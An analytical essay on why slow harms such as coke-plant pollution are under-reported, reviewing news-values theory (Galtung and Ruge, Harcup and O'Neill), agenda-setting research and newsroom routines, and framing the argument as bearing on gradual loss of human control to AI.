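# Why slow harms are under-reported: news values, the issue-attention cycle and the gradual loss of human control to AI

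## Slow harms, news events and public attention

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years through many small changes, with no single moment when it happens. Air pollution is the usual example. Scholars of journalism and public opinion have long suspected that such harms get less attention than their size warrants, because journalists prefer events that are short, unexpected and clear, and because the public tends to lose interest in a problem before anyone has solved it. Both ideas come from the study of ordinary news, but they are also relevant to the worry that people could gradually lose control over their economies and governments to artificial intelligence (AI), without any dramatic failure for reporters to write about.

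### Two harms from one plant

The Clairton Coke Works, a U.S. Steel plant near Pittsburgh that dates from 1901, bakes coal into coke, a fuel for blast furnaces. On 11 August 2025, workers there were trying to close and reopen a cast-iron gas valve made in 1953. When they pumped in pressurised water to clear out residue, the valve burst, and the escaping gas exploded within minutes. The explosion killed two people, injured 11 and caused about $52.5 million in property damage, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), the federal agency that investigated.

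The plant also emits sulphur dioxide, benzene and fine particles whenever it runs. Industrious Labs, an advocacy group for cleaner heavy industry, ran the industry's self-reported emissions through a health model from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The group estimated that Clairton's pollution causes between 37 and 66 premature deaths a year, according to WESA's *Coal-based steelmaking causes hundreds of premature deaths, billions in health costs nationwide* (2024). James Fabisiak, a public health researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that the method was fair but that modelled figures would not be precise, and a geographer at Penn State thought the estimates of health costs were probably too high. Even if the true toll were a tenth of the lower figure, the pollution would kill more people in a year than the explosion did.

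Records of emergency visits provide a second kind of evidence, which does not depend on a model of deaths. When another coke plant in the area closed in January 2016, emergency visits for respiratory trouble fell by about 20 per cent within weeks, and children's asthma visits fell by 41 per cent in the first month, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Respiratory Related E.R. Visits Decreased 20 Percent After Coal Processing Plant Closure*. The fall in visits revealed part of the harm that had not been visible while the plant was running.

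The explosion was an event. It had a clear start and end, so a reporter could tell it as one story, with a date, a place and two dead workers who could be named. The pollution is a process, and nobody can name the 37 people it killed, because 37 is the difference between the number who died and the number who would have died in cleaner air. Each death certificate gives a cause, heart attack or lung disease, that also kills people who live nowhere near a coke plant.

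(The distinction concerns how the harm arrives. It has little to do with how long the causes took. Clairton's employees had been cleaning valves with pressurised water, with no formal procedure for it, for at least three years before one burst.)

Events and processes can also overlap. On 24 December 2018 a fire wrecked Clairton's pollution controls, and the plant kept producing at its former capacity during months of repairs. *Impact of a Large Fire and Subsequent Pollution Control Failure* (Morphew, Venkat and colleagues, 2021) reports that adults in the local zip code made 133 urgent asthma visits in the 67 days from the fire, up from 73 over the same dates a year earlier. The first public alert came 16 days after the fire, partly because officials had expected the plant's stopgap measures to work and partly because an early check of emergency departments had found no rise in asthma.

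Journalists did cover the pollution. Six months after the 2025 explosion, *Pollution, safety issues plagued coke plant* (Altoona Mirror, 2026), by reporters from the Associated Press and Pittsburgh's Public Source, described the accident alongside the plant's long record of violations. But the article opens with the blast and turns to the pollution later. It also cites the county health department as saying that average particle pollution near the plant is 15 to 25 per cent lower than ten years ago. Slow improvements, like slow harms, lack a newsworthy moment. Clairton clearly illustrates the difference between sudden events and slow harms, but it is only one plant and no one has counted the stories, so we can't tell from it how much coverage slow harms lose in general.

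### Slow violence, and what breaks into view

Nixon (2011), a literary scholar, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*. He defined slow violence as violence that "occurs gradually and out of sight", with destruction that is delayed and scattered over time and space, and that people typically do not regard as violence at all. His examples include climate change, deforestation and toxic drift. He argued that people think of violence as newsworthy because it is "event focused, time bound, and body bound", whereas slow disasters are anonymous and "star nobody".

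Nixon extended the point to politics, arguing that a law against slow violence seldom produces results that a politician can show voters within two or four years. Politicians and many voters therefore treat slow violence as "critical yet not urgent" and put it off. He also argued that slow violence mainly harms the poor, whose troubles the media already overlook. Clairton fits that part of his account, since about a third of its residents live in poverty, according to KFF Health News' *Pennsylvania Town Faces Fallout From Trump’s Environmental Rule Rollback*.

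Slow violence overlaps with slow harm, but the two differ. Nixon included the long aftermath of sudden acts, such as the contamination that 67 American nuclear tests left in the Marshall Islands. The word "violence" also suggests that somebody is doing wrong, whereas a slow harm may have no culprit, or may come from thousands of people who each contribute a little and break no rule. Nixon argued from cases and from the work of writers such as Rachel Carson. His claim that the media neglect slow violence may well be right, but supporting it requires a count of coverage, which the book's introduction doesn't include.

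An older version of the idea puts less blame on a taste for spectacle. In *Public Opinion*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) argued that news reports the part of social conditions that has broken into view, rather than mirroring the conditions themselves. In his image, news may report when the first sprout comes through the soil, but not how the seed is germinating underneath. On this view, even a conscientious reporter who cares about asthma in Clairton has to wait for something definite, such as a published study, a fine or a burst valve, because the asthma itself provides no date for the story.

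### Coverage, concern and policy

"Attention" can mean coverage, public concern or policy response, and each can change without the others. Coverage is the amount of reporting an issue receives, which researchers measure by counting stories or minutes of airtime. Public concern is how important people tell pollsters the issue is. Policy response is what governments do about the issue through laws, budgets, permits and fines.

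Government policy can differ sharply from public opinion, as it did after the explosion at the Clairton coke plant. In November 2025, three months after the explosion, President Trump gave all 11 American coke plants a two-year exemption from stricter emission rules that his predecessor's administration had written. The EPA's defence was that the technology needed to meet the rules was not ready. KFF Health News reported that only one in five American adults, in a recent poll, supported rolling back environmental regulations. That poll does not measure concern in the sense used here, because a person can oppose a rollback when a pollster brings it up and still not name pollution as one of the country's main problems.

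### How coverage moves concern

Agenda-setting theory links news coverage to public concern. It holds that the news has considerable power over which issues people think about but limited power over what they think. The first well-known test was McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with the emphasis the news media had placed on each issue and concluded that voters learn in direct proportion to that emphasis. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) recounts how other researchers took the idea well beyond the United States in the three decades after the 1972 study.

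A match between two rankings does not show which one produced the other. Editors may print what their readers already worry about, or a war may push the same subject up both lists at once. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, pointed out that when surveys ask people how much news they follow, errors in the answers can create correlations with political opinion that do not reflect any effect of the media.

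Experiments get around this, because the researcher decides what each viewer sees. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder changed the order and emphasis of stories in real television broadcasts, without viewers noticing, and then asked the viewers which problems mattered. *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reported two such experiments. Television news strongly affected which problems viewers considered important. Viewers also gave more weight to problems featured prominently on the evening news when they judged the president's performance. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder backed the experiments with opinion surveys and found that viewers consider issues less important when the news does not cover them.

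The finding about presidents matters for slow harms. If voters judge leaders by the problems on the news, a leader who lets an unreported problem get worse loses little support, even among voters who would have minded if they had known.

Bartels considered these experiments the most convincing demonstrations of media effects up to that time, but he doubted that laboratory findings transfer easily to ordinary life, where people can change the channel or talk to a neighbour. The experiments also date from a period when large audiences shared a few broadcast channels. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) wrote that the field had reached a consensus that news tells people what to think about, but they predicted "another time of unsettled findings". There is therefore good reason to believe that coverage can raise concern, but much less evidence of how strongly it does so for people who now get their news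 from a phone.

The effect also varies with the issue. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, proposed that the news has more influence the less "obtrusive" an issue is, meaning the less people encounter it in their own lives. Zucker found agenda-setting effects for pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not for the cost of living or unemployment, which people experience directly. Most slow harms are unobtrusive in the same way as pollution. A person may notice their own cough, but can't tell from it that the whole town coughs more than it did ten years ago.

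A survey after the 2018 fire at Clairton suggests that direct perception of pollution can be weak. Researchers questioned 83 people with asthma, 39 of whom lived within ten miles of the plant. UPMC (2021) reported that 44 per cent of the whole group did not know about the excess pollution, although those nearest the plant had an 80 per cent higher risk of worsening symptoms than those farthest away. The sample was small, but the patients who did not know could not rely on their own lungs to detect the pollution, which is Zucker's point. News reports and official alerts before the survey had not reached them either. Coverage may therefore be necessary for concern about this sort of harm, but not sufficient.

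Writers on slow harms less often mention the second half of Zucker's theory, which is that the less time an issue has been prominent, the more news influences opinion about it. A slow harm lasts for decades, so on this theory the hundredth story about it will move opinion less than the first few did.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument about AI:

1. News organisations favour short, clear, unexpected events with identifiable actors. (Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up the classic list of such preferences in 1965.)
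2. Slow harms supply few of these features, and so get less coverage than sudden harms of equal size.
3. Public concern about a problem depends in large part on coverage.
4. Concern, once raised, tends to fade before the problem is solved. (The economist Anthony Downs named this pattern the issue-attention cycle in 1972.)
5. The gradual erosion of human control by AI, or gradual disempowerment, is a harm of this kind.

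The conclusion is that such an erosion will get too little sustained attention for people to correct it.

The first four premises concern newsrooms and the public, and researchers can check them against the past. Premise 2 is harder to check than it looks because it specifies harms "of equal size". Comparing coverage of two harms requires a measure of each that does not come from the news, such as a register of deaths. For Clairton's pollution, a death register would not be enough, which is why Industrious Labs needed a model. Premise 5 instead places a future or barely started process in a category based on pollution and similar harms, and evidence about pollution cannot show that the process belongs there.

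The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that a problem goes uncorrected unless the public is paying attention. This is doubtful as a general rule. Allegheny County's health department fined U.S. Steel more than $2 million in 2023 for violations at Clairton, and inspectors and air monitors keep working when there is no press coverage. The department's figures don't show why particle pollution fell over the decade, so they can't prove that routine regulation was the cause, but they make it hard to argue that nothing improves without headlines. Anyone who applies the argument to AI therefore has to say whether AI has comparable institutions with the power to act when the public isn't paying attention.

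Premises 1 and 2 describe a different failure from premise 4, though the two are easily confused. News values can keep a harm from being noticed at all, while the issue-attention cycle can cause people to lose interest in a harm that everyone has already noticed. In the first case coverage stays low throughout, and in the second it peaks and then declines over a long period. A critic who shows that a slow harm once filled the front pages has rebutted the first claim but not the second, since a problem has to become widely known before the public can tire of it.

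The remedies also differ. If nobody has noticed a harm, measurement helps, because a registry of asthma patients or a new set of air readings gives reporters dated findings to cover. If the public has noticed and moved on, another study will mostly tell people what they already know. A rule with a deadline or an agency with a budget is more useful at that point, provided it was set up while people still cared.

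## What makes something news

Premise 1, that news organisations favour short, clear and unexpected events with identifiable actors, owes most of its standing to *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965). Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, peace researchers in Oslo, wanted to know how a few of the world's events get into a newspaper while most do not, because governments and voters act on their picture of other countries and the news supplies much of that picture. The article lists twelve factors, offers some hypotheses about how they combine, and reports a test on the Norwegian press. Later writers have mostly remembered the list, but the test supports less of it than its reputation suggests.

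### The radio dial

Galtung and Ruge compared the world to an enormous set of radio stations, all broadcasting all the time. They pointed out that something is always happening to everybody, even during sleep, and that what people count as an event depends on their culture. Someone who spins the dial quickly hears a jumble, and has to stay with one station for a while before anything makes sense.

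Galtung and Ruge proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. They derived eight from what they called common-sense perception psychology and expected these to hold in any culture. They thought the other four were important at least in the north-western part of the world.

| Factor | An occurrence is more likely to become news if |
|---|---|
| 1. Frequency | it unfolds in about the time between two issues of the news medium |
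| 2. Threshold | it is large, or suddenly gets larger |
| 3. Unambiguity | it has one clear meaning |
| 4. Meaningfulness | it comes from a familiar culture, or affects the audience |
| 5. Consonance | it fits what people expect or want to happen |
| 6. Unexpectedness | it is unforeseen or rare, among things that are meaningful and consonant |
| 7. Continuity | the subject is already in the news |
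| 8. Composition | it balances the other items on the page or in the bulletin |
| 9. Elite nations | it concerns a powerful country |
| 10. Elite people | it concerns powerful or famous people |
| 11. Persons | a reporter can present it as the doing of particular individuals |
| 12. Negativity | its consequences are bad |

Frequency is the news value most relevant to slow harms. Galtung and Ruge defined an event's frequency as the time it needs to unfold and acquire meaning. They argued that the closer this time is to the interval between a newspaper's issues, the more likely the newspaper is to report the event. A murder suits a daily paper because it happens between one issue and the next, so the paper can tell a complete story in the morning. A dam takes years to build, and the press ignores it until the inauguration.

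The claim is about how well an event's pace fits the medium's, not how fast the event is. If one soldier dies every minute in a battle, a single death is too brief for a daily newspaper, which will report the battle instead. A newspaper that came out every minute might report the single death. Weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks can pick up some of the trends that a daily misses. By the same reasoning, the move from daily papers to live television and constantly updated websites should make slow harms even less likely to be reported, because it widens the gap between the harm's pace and the medium's. *Delving into the Discourse* (Caple and Bednarek, 2013), a review of research on news values, describes a challenge from Hoskins and O'Loughlin to the idea that the factor still works this way. They argue that live television both speeds up and slows down the events it covers.

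Threshold matters too, because the smallest increase a person can detect, which psychologists call the "just noticeable difference", gets larger as the starting level rises. In a footnote, Galtung and Ruge applied this to drama in the news, but it also fits slow harms. If a river gets slightly dirtier every year, each year's increase is small compared with the dirt already there, and there may never be a year when the increase alone is worth a story.

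A complicated event can still be unambiguous, provided people agree on what it means. On unexpectedness, Galtung and Ruge thought that regular, repetitive things attract little attention. A slow harm therefore becomes less newsworthy as it continues, because by the tenth year of a decline everyone expects it.

The eleventh factor, which they called personification, is the tendency to report an event as the deed of a named person or small group instead of the outcome of social forces. They gave five explanations and declined to choose between them:

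- Western culture treats people as masters of their own destiny.
- Readers find it easier to identify with, or against, a person.
- A person can act within a day, which suits the frequency of the news, whereas a structure is hard to pin down in time and space.
- The news already concentrates on elites, and this draws it towards individuals.
- Persons suit the way reporters work. A photographer can take a picture of a minister but not of a pension system, and one interview is enough for a story about one person, while a story about a structure takes many interviews, observation and data.

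Galtung and Ruge admitted that the last explanation might have cause and effect reversed, and that reporting techniques might have developed to suit an existing preference for stories about people. Which explanation is right matters more for slow harms than they implied. More money could help a newsroom report on structures if the obstacle is the cost of interviews and data, but it would help much less if the obstacle is a culture's belief in free will.

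The news preference for negative events helps slow harms less than sudden ones. Looking back on the 1965 article, Galtung (2020) compared this preference to driving, where a radio warning about a boulder round the next bend matters more than a report that the road ahead is smooth. But Galtung and Ruge had explained the preference partly by the fact that bad things usually happen faster than good ones. Bringing up a child takes many years, while an accident can kill an adult in a moment, and a house takes much longer to build than to burn down. Slow harms don't have this advantage of speed. For example, Galtung and Ruge thought that when an important person is ill, the press makes too much of the slightest improvement and too little of the steady decline.

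### Along the chain

Galtung and Ruge hypothesised that the factors work through selection, distortion and replication. Journalists are more likely to select an event that has more of the factors, and they then distort it by playing up whatever made it newsworthy. Replication means that everyone between the event and the reader does both again. For foreign news, Galtung and Ruge counted seven or eight steps, from the reporter in the field through the local, district and central bureaus of a news agency to the editor and the person who lays out the page. They assumed that readers select and distort in the same way.

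Mild preferences at each step can have a large combined effect over a chain that long. In an invented example, an item with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each of eight steps has about a two in three chance of reaching the page. If the chance at each step is 80 per cent, the item has only about a one in six chance.

Distortion can obscure slow harms even when they make the news. If a trend is reported because of one striking incident, everyone who handles the story has a reason to emphasise the incident, and an editor who needs to cut two paragraphs may cut the trend first.

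### Scoring a bridge

To show how the factors combine, Galtung and Ruge simplified by treating each factor as either present or absent, which gives every event a score from 0 to 12. Their additivity hypothesis was that a higher score makes an event more likely to become news. Their complementarity hypothesis was that an event low on one factor must be high on another to become news. Their exclusion hypothesis, which they thought too obvious to need much discussion, was that events low on both factors do not become news.

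Suppose that a road bridge in an American city falls down at rush hour and kills nine people. Elsewhere in the country, a state spends ten years weakening its bridge inspections: it lengthens the interval between visits, leaves inspectors' jobs unfilled and accepts shorter reports. No bridge there has fallen yet. An editor at an American daily might score the two like this:

| Factor | Fatal collapse | Ten years of weakening inspection |
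|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (over in seconds) | 0 (takes a decade) |
| Threshold | 1 (nine deaths at once) | 0 (no single year's change is large) |
| Unambiguity | 1 (plainly a disaster) | 0 (officials can call it efficiency) |
| Meaningfulness | 1 (readers drive over bridges) | 1 (the same) |
| Consonance | 1 (readers already think roads are in poor repair) | 1 (the same) |
| Unexpectedness | 1 (bridges rarely fall) | 0 (each year resembles the last) |
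| Continuity | 0 (bridges were not in the news) | 0 (the same) |
| Composition | 0 (the page needs no balancing) | 0 (the same) |
| Elite nations | 1 (United States) | 1 (United States) |
| Elite people | 0 | 0 |
| Persons | 0 (no individual brought it down) | 0 (many officials made small decisions) |
| Negativity | 1 | 1 (bridges become less safe) |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. For example, Galtung and Ruge's factor concerns who caused the event, and they counted accidents attributed to technical errors as low on it, even though reporters will certainly write about the dead and their families.

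If a story needs six points to get into the paper, the collapse gets in and the weakening inspections do not. But the inspections need only two more points, which don't have to come from frequency. If the state's governor had personally cut the money for inspectors, the story would gain an elite person and an individual to blame, and would reach six while still taking ten years to unfold. The collapse in the other state could also add two points. It would put bridges in the news, which would give the inspections story continuity, and Galtung and Ruge thought that a subject already in the news faces a lower threshold of size. The story would then reach six even though the state had changed nothing about its inspections since the week before.

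Galtung and Ruge pointed out that an event can meet exactly six of their twelve news factors in 924 different ways. They thought this variety might explain why the public doesn't notice the factors at work. Half of those combinations, 462, leave out frequency.

The theory is inconsistent here in a way that matters for slow harms. In the radio analogy, a listener cannot hear a signal outside the dial's range, however loud it is, so an event with the wrong frequency could never become news. In the scoring system, frequency is only one point in twelve, and a slow harm can make up for losing it by scoring on other factors. Galtung and Ruge never said which they believed. The scoring system seems closer to the truth, since newspapers do carry some stories about slow harms. But a slow harm tends to lose several points for the same reason. The inspections lost the points for frequency, threshold,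 unambiguity and unexpectedness because the change came in small steps over many years, so treating the four losses as independent would understate the handicap.

### Three crises in four newspapers

For their test, Galtung and Ruge collected 1,262 cuttings from four Oslo newspapers, two radical and two conservative. The cuttings covered the crises in the Congo and Cuba in July 1960 and in Cyprus in March and early April 1964. Four foreign news agencies supplied about 87 per cent of the material, so the test is better evidence about the agencies than about Norway.

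For each cutting, they recorded the countries involved, the rank of the people who appeared, and whether the events were good or bad. They also noted whether the focus was economic, political, social or cultural, and whose relations the story was about, such as those between East and West or between a colony and its mother country.

They expected news from distant countries to concentrate on elites, and it mostly did. In the stories about the Congo crisis, top Congolese leaders appeared in 47 per cent of items and top Belgian leaders in 15 per cent, while ordinary Belgians appeared slightly more often than ordinary Congolese. Only two of the 612 news items on Cyprus quoted an ordinary person. They also expected events to be more negative the lower the rank of the people involved, and 23 of 27 comparisons went that way, though the comparisons were not independent. A third hypothesis, that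 more distant nations get more negative news, showed no clear pattern. The fourth was that a culturally distant event has to seem relevant to the reader's own part of the world. More than half the stories on each crisis dealt with relations between the colony and its mother country, which fits the hypothesis, but all three crises were far from Norway and there was no nearby one for comparison.

None of the four hypotheses concerned frequency, unambiguity, unexpectedness or personification, the features that premise 1 relies on. The coding had no measure of how long an event took, so Galtung and Ruge could not have tested frequency. They noted that the Cyprus crisis had built up over a long time, but they studied only a few weeks of it to keep it comparable with the other two crises. Their case for frequency therefore rests on argument, using the examples of the murder, the dam and the soldier.

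Galtung and Ruge wrote that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates the presence of these factors", and they gave the same caution about the factors' effects on audiences. Joye, Heinrich and Wöhlert (2016), in *50 years of Galtung and Ruge*, argue that people stopped repeating these warnings as the article became a classic, and came to treat its hypotheses as the definitive list. The article was also partly advocacy, since Galtung and Ruge ended it by urging journalists to counteract all twelve factors.

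### Comparing the news with a baseline

A larger weakness is that all 1,262 items had already become news. Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that they had no separate record of what happened, so they could not measure how far the newspapers departed from it. Karl Erik Rosengren, a Swedish sociologist, centred his criticism on this problem. In *International News* (1974), he found most attempts to test the theory far from satisfactory because they neglected what he called extra-media data.

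The complementarity hypothesis shows why such data matter. Suppose the world produces equal numbers of events with both of two factors, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither, and journalists drop the events with neither. Every remaining event that lacks the first factor has the second, but only half of those with the first factor do. A researcher who looks only at newspapers will find that the factors seem to make up for each other, as Galtung and Ruge predicted. But the researcher would find the same pattern if journalists printed everything and events with neither factor didn't occur. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs a record from outside the news.

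Rosengren also thought that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove, although parts of it were quite testable. There are 924 ways to score six, so the theory fits whether or not a slow harm is reported. If the harm stays out of the paper, it lacked frequency, and if it gets in, something else must have compensated. Galtung and Ruge had nearly conceded the point themselves when they remarked that one can always explain away an exception by invoking some special circumstance. The theory becomes testable if a researcher fixes the scores and the floor before looking at the newspapers.

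In 1969, Raymond Smith had already compared the *New York Times*'s coverage of relations between India and China with an outside record, the Indian government's White Papers on the subject. This was a better design than the Norwegian one, because the White Papers let him see what the newspaper had left out. But they were issued by one of the two governments in the dispute, and they consist largely of dated exchanges, so they can't show much about how a newspaper treats changes that have no date.

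Joye used more data, comparing four Belgian newspapers from 1986 to 2006 with EM-DAT, an international database of natural and technological disasters. Joye and colleagues report that the papers ignored 70.8 per cent of the disasters. Half the space they gave to disasters went to European ones, although eight out of ten disasters happened in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The results strongly support proximity and size as factors in what gets reported. Joye also found that the papers concentrated on the dramatic event and paid little attention to its causes or aftermath, which he linked to the factor of frequency.

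That last finding supports the frequency factor more directly than any other result in these tests, and it is plausible because causes and aftermaths are usually the slow parts of a disaster. But a disaster database mostly lists events, so the comparison shows that newspapers neglect the slow parts of sudden harms, not how they treat harms that are slow throughout.

### British page leads in 1999 and 2014

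Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill, two British journalists turned academics, started with published stories and asked which of the twelve factors each one contained. For *What Is News?* (2001), they examined 1,276 page leads (the most prominent story on each news page) from the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* in March 1999.

They found unambiguity in 589 stories, more than any other factor, and elite people in 588, though many of these people were soap stars and footballers. Frequency came third, with 472 stories, or 37 per cent. Another 454 stories referred to something negative and 417 to persons, while only 276 involved unexpectedness. They thought the figure for frequency was surprisingly low. Many stories had no clear timescale, and many were about issues, trends or speculation rather than events. They therefore objected that Galtung and Ruge were wrong to assume that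 news starts with an event, which journalists then select or reject.

This is a real difficulty for premise 1, but the 37 per cent is the share of published stories that were quick events, while the premise is about the chance that a quick event gets published. The figure would show a strong preference for quick events if they made up a tenth of everything the papers could have reported, but it would show avoidance if they made up 60 per cent. Harcup and O'Neill had no such baseline, and they acknowledged that content analysis can't show which stories an editor rejected or never noticed.

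Their counts are stronger evidence against a floor at six. Their totals add up to 3,971 factors across 1,276 stories, or about three each. By that standard, the ten years of weakening inspections, which scored four, would have been an above-average page lead. The comparison is rough, because they may have been stricter in awarding a factor than the imaginary editor was. They described their own figures as only broadly indicative, after struggling with questions such as what an unambiguous event is. Another of their questions, whether 20 deaths in ten road accidents are bigger or smaller than five deaths in one rail crash, bears directly on slow harms. Galtung and Ruge's threshold factor doesn't answer it, because it doesn't specify whether to add up the deaths before measuring them.

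Harcup and O'Neill proposed ten news values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-up and the newspaper's own agenda. They left out frequency and unambiguity, which they thought often come from how someone manages or writes a story. Public relations firms arrange events to suit the press, and journalists are skilled at finding a small, reportable event within a longer one.

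In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) repeated the exercise on 711 page leads published in ten British newspapers in November 2014. They found bad news in 442 of the leads (62 per cent), surprise in 345 and entertainment in 332. Magnitude appeared in just 165, which suggests that the size of a harm does little to get it into the paper. Their new list had fifteen values, including conflict, drama, exclusivity, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability", meaning how likely people are to share a story on social media.

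Some of these additions could favour slow harms. Exclusivity covers polls and investigations that a newspaper carries out itself, and a newspaper can publish those on whatever day it likes. Graphics can help as well. One of the most shared items on Twitter in 2014 was a *Telegraph* graphic of the Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces over a period of time, and Harcup and O'Neill took it as support for an earlier finding that data over time can attract readers without a conventional news "peg". (The deaths came from a war, so it is an example of reporting a total, not of reporting a slow harm.)

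The 2014 coding used the ten news values from 2001, so it didn't measure frequency. Galtung and Ruge had proposed frequency nearly fifty years earlier, and it is the factor most relevant to slow harms. The 2001 list omitted it on the basis of one month of British newspapers, without comparing their coverage with what they left out.

Researchers have also studied journalists' preferences by interviewing them or watching them work, which Galtung and Ruge had called the proper test of their ideas. Sophia Peterson interviewed journalists at *The Times* of London around 1980 and concluded that their criteria produced a picture of "erratic, dramatic and uncomplicated surprise", which is close to premise 1. Murray Masterton interviewed senior journalists and journalism teachers in 63 countries in the 1980s and reported that they agreed on three essentials: interest, timeliness and clarity. Ida Schultz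 observed Danish television journalists at work and also found timeliness among the six values that dominated their choices.

Clarity as a news value supports the premise that slow harms are under-reported. Timeliness supports it less, because a story can be timely even when its subject is slow. A new study is news on the day it is published, even if it describes forty years of soil erosion.

### Features that journalists supply

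Harcup and O'Neill repeatedly had trouble with the news value of unambiguity, because many stories gave a clear meaning to something unclear, such as NATO's bombing of Serbia or the effects of the government's budget. The *Daily Mail* presented the new minimum wage as bad news for both employers and workers, but another paper could have presented it as good news for either. Nobody could tell from the story alone whether the event itself was clear or bad, or whether the reporter had made it seem so.

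In 1990 the German communication researcher Joachim Friedrich Staab proposed a theory in which, as Caple and Bednarek explain it, journalists ascribe news factors to a story. By stressing one aspect of an event over another, a reporter can give it different news factors and a different meaning. Galtung and Ruge had partly anticipated this with their idea of distortion, but in their account journalists exaggerate the features that got an event selected. In Staab's account journalists have more freedom and may be the ones who make the event newsworthy.

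Caple and Bednarek separate three things that researchers have called news values: features of the event itself, journalists' beliefs about what their audience will find newsworthy, and qualities that words and pictures construct in the story. The bridge scores above belong to the first kind, because "takes a decade" is scored as a fact about inspections. Harcup and O'Neill counted the third kind and, with some misgivings, inferred the second from it. If a critic shows that journalists can write up almost anything as clear and surprising, that is evidence about the third kind and may not affect the first.

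The cultural theorist Stuart Hall regarded news values as an ideology that journalists mistake for neutral routine. Rosengren thought that Galtung and Ruge's theory was too psychological and needed to include economics and politics. Both arguments are about why journalists prefer some stories to others, and both could be right without making those preferences any weaker.

Staab's objection does change premise 1, however. If journalists supply some of the qualities that make an occurrence short, clear and unexpected, then these are not all fixed properties that a slow harm must always lack, and it can get into the news whenever a reporter finds a way to write it. To give the bridge story a surprise, a person and a date, a reporter could look for the memo in which an engineer warned the state, find the engineer, and publish on the anniversary of the last full inspection.

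But this takes work, and somebody has to think the work worthwhile. A bridge collapse has a date and a death toll, so every reporter in the city can write about it by evening. To cover the inspections, a reporter needs several weeks to spare, a document and a source who will talk. The fact that reporters look for a date and a person also suggests that editors prefer stories that have them.

A safer version of premise 1 is therefore that journalists readily report events that are already short, clear, unexpected and tied to identifiable people, and tend to recast other subjects in that form when they have the means. Interviews with journalists support the preference for clarity and surprise fairly well. The preference for short events is less well supported. There is a good argument for it and some indirect evidence from the Belgian newspapers, but none of these studies tested whether harms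 that took longer to unfold were less likely to get into the news.

The weaker premise no longer guarantees premise 2, because a slow harm that journalists recast often enough might get as much coverage as a sudden one. Checking whether it does requires counting stories, but the counts can mislead because recasting changes what the coverage is about. A front-page story about the governor who removed the funding for inspectors would count as coverage of bridge safety, but many readers would think the governor was the problem and that it ended when he left office.

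## Why newsrooms prefer events, and whether they are right to

Journalists' preference for events could come from the way newsrooms work or from what audiences want. If editors are following their readers' tastes, a newspaper that prints more about slow harms will lose some of those readers. Readers might welcome more of these stories if the cause is instead deadlines and budgets. The preference may also be sensible, since most people have little time for news and may only need to hear about a problem once it becomes acute.

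### Deadlines, beats and budgets

An editor on a daily newspaper doesn't know in the morning what will happen that day, but needs about as many stories by evening as the paper ran the day before. The safest plan is to send reporters where something reportable happens most days, so news organisations station them at police headquarters, courts and city halls to cover arrests, verdicts and votes. Gaye Tuchman, an American sociologist who observed reporters at work, called this arrangement a "news net" in *Making News* (1978).

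A court reporter can hand in a finished story most afternoons, but a reporter covering soil erosion can't. Tuchman thought the early women's movement was similarly hard to cover, because much of its work was changing how people thought about issues, which doesn't happen in a particular building on a particular day.

Beats also leave gaps between subjects. For *Major International Issues Undercovered By the News Media*, Shaver, Robbins and colleagues (2024) asked journalists how they choose foreign stories, and asked aid workers and diplomats what journalists miss. Staff of the World Diabetes Foundation told them that the media rarely cover what happens to people with diabetes during a war. Health reporters write about diabetes and foreign correspondents write about wars, so the subject falls outside both beats.

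Old decisions about where to put reporters have lasting effects too. A writer at the *New York Times Magazine* told Shaver and colleagues that the *Times* had only three offices in Africa but many in Europe, largely because news organisations opened bureaus there after the Second World War. Some bureaus stay open because the paper doesn't want to dismiss an assistant who has worked there for 25 years, or because the city suits a correspondent with children. These are decent reasons, but they are unrelated to what readers want to know.

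Reporters on a beat also depend on officials, who are easy to reach and whose statements count as news. In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett gave one consequence of this dependence the name "indexing". As he restated it in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (Bennett, 2003), the press sounds alarms in proportion to the conflict among powerful political players. If both parties in a state legislature voted to cut the bridge-inspection budget, neither has a reason to call a press conference about it, and a reporter looking for opposing quotations will not find them at the capitol. A problem that successive governments have all tolerated is especially likely to have no official critic.

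Stories about structures also take more work, because of the extra interviews and data that Galtung and Ruge mentioned. A reporter who usually writes one story a day would give up 30 stories to spend six weeks investigating bridge inspections, and the records may show that the inspections were fine. An editor with a small staff might reasonably prefer to cover a collapse, which is certain to be worth printing, even if she thinks the inspections matter more.

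Bennett argued that some problems go uninvestigated because they are too complex to report easily or too expensive to justify assigning a reporter. He also disputed that the market had forced newsrooms to soften their coverage. Quality news sells, he wrote, but it costs more to produce. Local newspapers and television stations made record profits in the 1990s while their audiences shrank, because advertisers would not have paid premium rates for most of the people who left. If Bennett is right, an outlet can profitably neglect slow harms even if its readers never asked for less coverage of them.

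Not every newsroom works the same way. The managing editor of the *Christian Science Monitor* told Shaver and colleagues that her paper tries to remember important stories that have dropped out of view. But this goes against the ordinary routine, and an editor has to find reporters to do it.

### What readers click on

Experiments on headlines provide some of the best evidence about audiences, because researchers can see what people clicked on without asking them. Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became very popular by testing its headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each visitor one at random and recorded the clicks.

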